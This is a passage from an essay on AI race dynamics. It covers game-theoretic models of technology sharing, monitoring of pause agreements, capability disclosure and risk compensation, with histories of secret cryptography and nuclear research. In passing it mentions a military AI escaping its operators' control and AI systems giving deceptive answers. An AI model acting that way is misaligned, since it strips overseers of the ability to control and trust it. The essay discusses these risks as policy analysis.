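- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the follower keeps racing however far behind it is, but not so valuable that the leader would never share them. When they are worth less, a large gap is no obstacle, because a distant follower either accepts the bargain or gives up on its own. The stakes of the transformative system also have to be high. If the penalty for losing is smaller in the same example, the leader refuses to share at every gap because it no longer fears a race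 enough.

The gap is measured in abstract discoveries, so nobody can say whether a six-month lag in real AI would count as one, two or three. It is still useful to know that, in general, a follower needs to be close enough to threaten the leader but far enough behind to doubt that it would win.

A leader might prefer to pay the follower in cash and keep all its own technology. That can fail because the gap would grow until the follower was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A follower that expects this will not agree to the deal. Technology transfers keep the follower strong enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal.

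When civilian developers publish all their research, a military programme has no reason to give anything up in exchange for it. A government therefore cannot offer access to that research in return for restraint.

### What the nuclear precedent supports

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Some of those countries were close to being able to build a bomb, which made the superpowers more willing to bargain. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries have been able to develop nuclear weapons and only nine have done so.

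Another reason for this was that many countries relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. And the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognised kept their arsenals. The treaty is therefore better evidence that a bargain can restrain middle-sized powers than that one can restrain a great power's military AI programme.

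A more ambitious scheme had already failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the negotiations from 1944 to 1951, finds that such radical schemes can win broad support. That support was not enough to get the United States and the Soviet Union to trust each other with the technology.

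### Catching a programme that cheats

A military programme could join a sharing agreement, read everything and hold back its best work. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain they describe can survive even if the leader cannot detect secret research, when the transformative system is a long way off or accidents are likely or damaging, because the follower then gains too little from cheating. This finding is less reassuring close to the end of a race.

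Gan examines how much monitoring two countries would need if they agreed to pause capability research. If one country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it can restart its own programme, and both are then in the race they wanted to avoid. In one example with invented payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a follower from cheating.

Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring therefore has to become faster and more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. The pause in the AI Futures Project's plan is supposed to last five years.

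The follower's compute matters too. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A state that can pool its country's chips in a secret programme would therefore be among the hardest to include in such an agreement. The tools for this monitoring are still at an early stage. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing them.

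## Sharing safety methods and disclosing capabilities

A developer can publish its safety methods or disclose what its systems can do while keeping its algorithms and weights private. In principle, a military programme can't learn from either how to build a stronger system. Shared safety methods might make the programme's AI less dangerous, and disclosure might stop the programme from racing to close a lead that doesn't exist, but both can also backfire.

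### The case for publishing safety methods

Civilians want a secret programme to read safety research, but not capability research. If a military AI could escape its operators' control and harm everyone, it is better for everyone that those operators know how best to prevent it.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to governments. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers from an AI. Classifying the method would make the country safer for a while but leave its adversaries using worse methods. Publishing it would make the adversaries safer too, and the United States would keep its lead in capability. The essay estimates that publishing would give up "one second of lead time". It concedes that state agencies would not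 publish voluntarily and argues that democratic institutions should compel them. Those institutions could not compel a foreign army, but civilian developers can publish safety methods without getting anything in return and would still benefit if the army used them.

A small extension of the Armstrong model shows that this argument depends on the follower's enmity. In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a team's performance by one unit, and the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose a new method halves the performance lost to safety. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can then reach a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, whether or not the follower also has the method. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader can reach 0.67 if it keeps the method private but only 0.5 if it shares it, because a follower that can win more safely is more tempted to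 overtake.

Sharing therefore brings no benefit in a model where the leader always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. It helps if the follower might win, or might field something dangerous without winning. Both are plausible for a secret programme, since outsiders do not know how far along it is, and it could even be ahead. In a plain-language summary of their research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader if losers can cause disasters too. Civilians can make a safety method available to a programme they have never heard of by publishing it.

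### Methods that also improve performance

Many safety methods also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model both more reliable and a better product. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* concedes this overlap but says its extent varies. Tests, monitoring systems and tools for studying a model's inner workings mostly help with safety, while other methods are mixed. The paper recommends sharing mixed methods without the details that would improve capability and, where those details can't be removed, accepting a small disadvantage.

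The concession is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that alignment methods do not help win wars. An army cannot rely on a weapon that ignores orders, so a technique that makes AI more obedient has military value even if it does not raise the system's test scores.

A careless developer also has little reason to adopt a published safety method that only slows it down. It is more likely to adopt one that also improves its product, but by publishing such a method the civilian developer gives up more of its lead. Tests that need little time or money are a partial exception, because even a careless developer may want to know that its system is about to fail.

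### When developers spend added safety on speed

A developer may also offset added safety by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues found this effect, called risk compensation, in their model of two states.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. This can happen in a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, where a developer can gain performance only by accepting less safety. The discovery makes each level of performance safer, so a developer that had been holding back for safety's sake can now push performance further, and competition gives it a reason to do so. The added risk can cancel the discovery's entire safety benefit.

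A developer cannot turn added safety into speed if it is already at what the model calls the performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive, so its risk falls. Developers that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary. Among those who read a published safety method, a hostile military programme that is already going as fast as it can may therefore be the one whose risk falls most reliably, provided that it adopts the method. A moderately careful company is more likely to cancel the safety gain by going faster.

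Modeling Cooperation notes in its footnotes that the model assumes a safety method does not move the performance boundary itself, which is doubtful for methods such as human feedback. It also notes that a safety improvement would raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, so this is highly unlikely in practice. The more realistic worry is that developers use up part of the benefit.

Risk compensation does not require a race. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a single laboratory that chooses how capable to make its AI after outsiders have done some amount of safety work. For illustration, let the chance of avoiding disaster be e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety work. Let life without AI be worth 1 to the laboratory, each unit of capability add 1, and a disaster be worth 0. The laboratory then does best by choosing C = S − 1:

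| Safety work by outsiders | Capability the laboratory chooses | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

With little safety work, the laboratory builds nothing and there is no danger, so more safety work raises the risk by making it worthwhile to build. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

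Later safety work made each flight much safer because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. The illustration leaves out this possibility because it assumes the laboratory can gain without limit from more capability. The evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in motor racing, where a little more speed can decide the result. An AI race is probably closer to motor racing than to commercial aviation, at least until developers run out of chips or other means of going faster.

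### When racers know who is ahead

Disclosing capabilities raises a different problem, because it can change how rivals behave without giving them any new technique. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger can be. They compared three cases. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 (µ = 2), the results are:

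- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the risk of disaster is 0. Each team has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises that chance, but it also adds risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At complete safety the two effects balance, so neither team gains by cutting.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 0.33. A team sets its safety at half its capability, since a weak team has to take chances to win. The winner is the better of two random draws, which averages 1.33, so its average safety is 0.67.
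- If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 0.42. The leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and three times out of four the lead is less than 1.

Real developers know a good deal about their own systems, so a decision to disclose usually means moving from the second case to the third. Whether that raises the risk depends on enmity and on µ, as the formulas for two teams show:

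| µ | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In the last row, disclosure makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity and µ are both low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

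### When luck helps decide the winner

In the Armstrong model, the team with the best performance always wins, however small its advantage. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck also affects who wins. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−m × gap)), where the gap is its advantage in performance and m measures how decisive that advantage is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

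In their main example, disclosure makes the race more dangerous only if m is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer.

Disclosing capabilities reduces risk when rivals learn that they are far apart, because they then compete less. But if they learn that they are close, the risk increases, because each can win by cutting slightly more safety than the other. Close rivals have much less reason to do this when luck also affects who wins, since a small cut then improves their odds by only a few percentage points. Luck does less to restore caution when capabilities are secret, because a weak state that suspects it is behind still takes risks, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

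Disclosing capabilities can make little difference to the risk, even in a fully decisive race. For the values in that example (µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9), the Armstrong formulas give a risk of about 0.49 whether capabilities are private or public.

Nobody has measured m for AI, but it may rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and spending on the bomb rose steeply. If AI follows the same pattern, disclosure will be safest early, while nobody knows what will work, and most dangerous near the end, when governments will most want to know who is ahead.

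### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

Two models from 2026 support the opposite conclusion, because in them secrecy makes it harder for rivals to hold back. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such an agreement is hard to reach.

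In one model, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. Past that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either can stop first and trust the other to follow.

If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, the average delay must exceed 15 years for this to happen, so delay alone leads to this outcome only under extreme secrecy.

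Shorter delays matter if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop at all:

- If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still agree to stop on a set date, because waiting for proof would take too long. They might also race on.
- If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each prefers to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops.
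- If it takes less than about 7 months, it is worth stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A moderate improvement in transparency could therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would make possible.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. If firms agree to work at half speed and see each other's progress a year late, one that cheats can gain the equivalent of six months' full-speed work before its rival responds. When the danger is low, firms will not hold back even if the delay is very short. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is below some limit. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay.

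These results are compatible with the Armstrong model. Its teams choose their safety once and cannot respond afterwards, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in the 2026 models keep watching each other, so each can hold back for as long as the other does. They also get a different kind of information. A test score that puts a rival two weeks behind might start a sprint, but proof that the rival has stopped training larger systems gives the other side a reason to stop as well. Developers could in principle disclose whether they are keeping to an agreed limit without publishing exactly how strong their systems are.

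In all of these models, both sides have the same kind of information. A secret military programme, however, can see how far ahead civilian developers are and when they slow down, while the civilians cannot see whether the programme has slowed down too. They therefore cannot make their restraint depend on its behaviour. Disclosure by the civilians alone could still lead the programme to slow down if it is racing because it overestimates their capabilities.

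### How governments react to what they learn

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with several historical races. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then he sped it up. An American launch attempt failed that December, and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

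Knowing that it is far behind can discourage a country from racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, could see that a race against the established nuclear powers would be futile. They also had other reasons for restraint, including the prospect of international retaliation.

The missile race of the late 1950s shows how a false disclosure can mislead a rival. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that it had four, compared with 40 of their own. Better information earlier might have prevented some of the build-up, but learning the truth in 1961 did not end the race, and the United States went on to produce more than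 1,000 missiles by 1965. AI companies also have commercial reasons to boast, and a foreign government may struggle to tell an exaggerated announcement from a real advance.

A government may respond to a developer's disclosure by taking the developer over, as Bostrom expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Proof that one company was close to AGI would strengthen the case for such a programme, and a takeover could turn an open civilian laboratory into a secret military one.

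A government that does not know what an AI company can do cannot regulate it properly or stop it in an emergency. A developer can brief its government confidentially to avoid alerting foreign rivals, though the government could still take over the company.

A foreign government could respond with force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race in which the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, including over its rivals' nuclear weapons. A state that expects to lose such a race has reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. If it can steal the leader's work instead, it may be able to keep up. Strong security therefore helps the leader keep its lead but may also make an attack more likely.

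By the same reasoning, rivals are less likely to attack a leader that publishes its science, because they can keep up without attacking, and more likely to attack one that reveals a large and growing advantage. This assumes that AI will increase military power suddenly, an extreme premise that Katzke and Futerman adopt from supporters of a race and do not defend. If AI improves military power only gradually, a rival has more time to catch up and less reason to risk a war.

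### Revealing enough without revealing too much

An agreement to limit AI development needs enough disclosure for states to trust it. But inspectors who check for compliance may learn military secrets, and if they learn too much, states would rather pay for an arms race. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than most AI. Inspections work best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and when it is not closely integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. States could also keep those sites separate from the computers that run their military AI,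 so inspectors would learn little else. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to spot. Anthropic's figures on its training compute give reason to take the concern about better algorithms seriously.

They also think the inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, because each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In an example adapted from their payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state then does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But if it values racing alone at 9, because it expects to control what it builds, that chance must be above 50 per cent. Each side therefore has to disclose less if its rival believes that winning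 the race is dangerous.

Companies can disclose less by using an intermediary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, to track models that the public has not seen. Evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing its methods. This is much easier to set up among civilian companies than with a secret military programme, the rival they know least about, because the programme would first have to admit that it exists.

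## Whether secret state programmes run ahead of public research

Civilian developers cannot inspect a programme that nobody admits to, so they have to guess how far along it is. The case against openness assumes that the programme has everything civilians publish plus discoveries of its own. In cryptography and nuclear fission, historians can now compare what secret researchers knew with what the public knew at the time.

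### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces had to distribute keys in enormous quantities. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proved that people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In what is now called public-key encryption, the recipient gives everyone a key that scrambles messages and keeps private the key that unscrambles them. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea came to him in bed and the proof took a few minutes.

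He could not make it practical, but his colleague Clifford Cocks did in November 1973. In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and releases only the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, so the method is secure only if they are hard to recover from the product.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of GCHQ's work, presented the general idea at a public conference in June 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA, a practical cipher that includes Cocks's as a special case. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the American government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. That December it began releasing six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention, as Times Higher Education's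 *Going to war over prime numbers* reported. GCHQ's work therefore stayed secret for about two decades after public researchers had caught up.

A longer lead concerned a way of breaking ciphers. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a known way and tracks how the cipher changes that difference. The key cancels out of the difference when the cipher mixes it in, which makes the cipher much easier to break.

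IBM designed DES to resist this attack. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed the technique and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Shamir soon applied it to DES. Because of IBM's precautions, they still needed more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text, far too much for a practical attack.

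| Discovery | In secret | In public | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cipher based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976, as a written report | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |
| Knapsack ciphers | not found | October 1977 | none |
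| Digital signatures | not found | 1976 | none |

The three-month figure is too low, since Ellis says that his colleague Malcolm Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it up. In the last two rows, public researchers were first. Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not anticipated knapsack ciphers, which turned out to be weak. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and are now essential to online commerce.

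The table can only include secrets that were later disclosed. If an agency made a discovery in 1975 that outsiders have still not matched, the table would omit it, so the true leads may have been longer than those shown. Agencies also choose what to declassify, and may prefer to release discoveries that make them look good.

GCHQ had a six-year lead in the idea of public-key encryption, but it got little from being first and had no comparable lead in using the technique. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, explained that the calculations were demanding for the computers of the time, and that the technique became indispensable only when companies built the internet and needed it. He also admitted that the agency had not been keen to share its work with academics. Schneier's explanation is less convincing. He thinks GCHQ's staff did not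 see public-key encryption as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, but Ellis describes that problem as the start of the story.

### Who discovers the attacks now

In 2026 a company passed new cryptographic research to the government. Anthropic described how one of its researchers, working with the model Mythos Preview, found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The company told HAWK's designers in June and sent the American government a copy before publishing. On 30 November it published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems that the next generation of encryption relies on.

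Two days later the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The discoveries were separate from the published lattice attack. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government.

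Britain's GCHQ once kept public-key encryption secret, but this time civilian companies made the discovery. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

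This is good evidence that companies have caught up with the agencies in at least part of cryptography, but it does not prove that the NSA was surprised. An agency that already knew of a weakness would have good reason to hide that knowledge. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods that were already barred from its most sensitive networks. That instruction would fit either secret knowledge or ordinary caution.

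The public still knows very little about the new weaknesses. The two companies will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. In ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the head of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed on "something" but could not give details. So the American government is again ahead of the public in cryptography, this time because companies told it what they had found. The lead may be short, because two laboratories made such discoveries separately within a few months and warned in their statement that American laboratories are not the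 only ones.

### Szilárd's campaign

Before any government asked them to, nuclear physicists tried to keep a hostile state from reading their work. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from their letters and interviews. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

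The discovery in Berlin that uranium nuclei can split made the matter urgent in January 1939. A bomb or reactor would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, who was studying this question at Columbia University in New York, answered Szilárd's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication a matter of scientific morality.

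In March the Columbia physicists found that fission does release neutrons. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that month, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had made the same discovery and published it, and Fermi then thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because they could read his work but he could not read theirs.

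On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French to propose a pact. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. British physicists promised to support it, as did a group in Washington. Joliot refused a week later. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to a letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found several reasons:

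- Joliot believed in open science on principle.
- He expected someone else to publish first, which could cost his team both the credit and the money to develop nuclear power.
- The pact seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of Columbia. Nobody of Fermi's standing had written to support it.
- An American press release wrongly stated that a Washington group had already announced the French result.
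- Manuscripts passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and Weart credits the French paper with prompting official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. A pact might have delayed that research, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing such experiments, but it could hardly have done so for long, because Germans had discovered fission.

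### What secrecy hid and what it revealed

The second attempt at secrecy was more successful. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group, took Szilárd's side and Fermi complied.

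Later that year German physicists measured the absorption themselves and got far too high a figure. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war, but the story now looks less simple. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities, and army officials seem to have decided that pure graphite would cost too much.

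Even if the secret mattered as much as Weart thinks, it worked only because the Germans made a mistake when they repeated the experiment. It also misled allies in Britain. French physicists who had fled there were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilárd persuaded him to hold his paper back. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection to bombs, published their observation of the first step in that process. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee to screen American papers on fission, long before the United States entered the war. Physicists ran it themselves. An admiral had suggested that scientists censor themselves when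 Szilárd asked the government for help in April.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by anything. The paper drew no response abroad, which the bookseller Ptak attributes to American secrecy. Early in 1942 Flyorov looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and noticed that the well-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the British bomb project by then, so his letter may not have been decisive, but he had reached the right conclusion from public sources alone. Withholding papers kept technical details from the Soviet Union, but it also let an attentive reader infer which subject the Americans considered most important.

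### The wrong rival

American scientists wrongly feared that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because Germans had discovered fission and started official research early. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale effort. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The United States achieved the first chain reaction that December and later spent as much as 0.4 per cent of its national output on the project in a single year.

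The programme that did catch up belonged to an ally, the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies passed the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of the spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which gave Soviet scientists confidence that it was genuine. They badly needed that confidence because they had reason to expect execution if their first test failed. They copied the design for that test in August 1949.

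The design was especially valuable because Britain and America had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to separate enough uranium-235 for a simple bomb. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, so the stolen design made control of the ore supply less effective. Export controls on AI chips could fail similarly if a follower learned how to get more out of the chips it has.

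Published information also helped the Soviet programme. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, the American government released Smyth's history, partly to define what former staff could discuss. It left out a great deal, but Soviet engineers could learn from it how large the effort had been, which methods might work and which problems they would have to solve. The essay concludes that spying probably saved the Soviet Union some time, but that the country could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

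In the following decades, governments continued to misjudge their rivals' secret programmes, sometimes overestimating them and sometimes underestimating them. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, but it had only about 30 of the main type in 1956. The Americans similarly overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the "missile gap". But they had earlier expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than the four years it needed to build an atomic bomb. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, in the belief that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

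### Whether armed forces lead in AI

Secret programmes in cryptography and nuclear weapons were ahead when they had most of the experts or facilities the work required. In 1970 hardly anyone outside government did serious cryptography, but the government's advantage shrank once universities and companies took an interest. The atomic bomb needed enormous factories with no commercial use at the time, and only a state would pay for them.

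AI research needs skilled people and expensive equipment, but companies already have both because they expect to make money. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. The agreements the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, about 2 per cent of that quarterly spending. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and AI companies offer leading researchers many times that.

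American agencies also behave like customers of commercial AI companies. Under its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aims to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release. It would have little reason to hurry if it had better models of its own. The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos likewise suggests that the agency had nothing as good in-house. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because a sufficiently secret project might be unknown to the officials who write strategies and buy software, and a government might keep buying ordinary models partly to hide a better one.

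The United States could afford such a project. Spending 0.4 per cent of national output would now come to roughly $120 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's autumn rate of spending on compute and infrastructure. It would be harder to move chips and researchers out of the companies that already have them without anyone noticing. A government in a hurry would more probably take over a company, and its military programme would then start from that company's civilian lead.

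The best evidence about China concerns compute. By Parrack's figures, a secret Chinese programme would need every known chip in China, plus hidden chips equal to another 80% of that number, to match an American company with a fifth of US compute. Taking all the known chips would also leave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot with nothing to train on, so their releases would stop. A Chinese military lead in general capability would therefore have to come almost entirely from better methods or theft. China's armed forces could have better methods than anyone outside knows about, and Beijing's plan to keep the most sensitive models inside the country would make that harder to detect.

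### What a secret programme could still hide

Ideas are easy to hide. Ellis needed a few minutes and no equipment to work out his idea, and a small group could find a better training method without buying anything that an outsider would notice. Testing the method on a large model would be harder to hide.

Kaplan states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which allows a rough estimate of the scale. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and draw about 40 megawatts, including cooling. The largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt, 25 times as much. The same run would need fewer chips and less power with newer hardware.

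A state could plausibly hide a site of that size, especially on a military base or inside an ordinary commercial data centre. But final training runs took up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a programme had to do all the other work itself in the same 100 days, it would need some 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts. It could spread the experiments over several years and sites, but it would then take longer.

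Openness therefore affects how well a secret programme can hide, as well as how fast it can progress. A programme that could skip all the experiments by relying on publications or spies would need only about a tenth of the chips and power, which would make it much easier to hide. It could follow its sources quickly, but it would need its own experiments to get ahead of them.

A secret state programme could lead more easily in narrow military uses, where civilians do little work and much of the data is classified. A model trained on decades of submarine recordings might be the best in the world at finding submarines but ordinary at everything else. It would not appear in public rankings, and its performance would be weak evidence of who was closer to superintelligence.

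### Signs of a hidden programme

Chip purchases are probably the most useful sign of a secret programme, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and those companies know their large customers. The sign is weaker for China, which makes some of its own chips and obtains foreign ones through intermediaries. An agency that rents computing from a commercial provider makes no unusual chip purchase.

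Power use and construction can reveal a very large undeclared data centre, but not a secret project inside a declared one. Satellites can spot the building and its cooling equipment, and electricity companies have to plan for it years ahead, but neither can tell what the computers inside are doing. A 400-megawatt site on a military base would be much more suspicious than the same site run under a cloud company's name.

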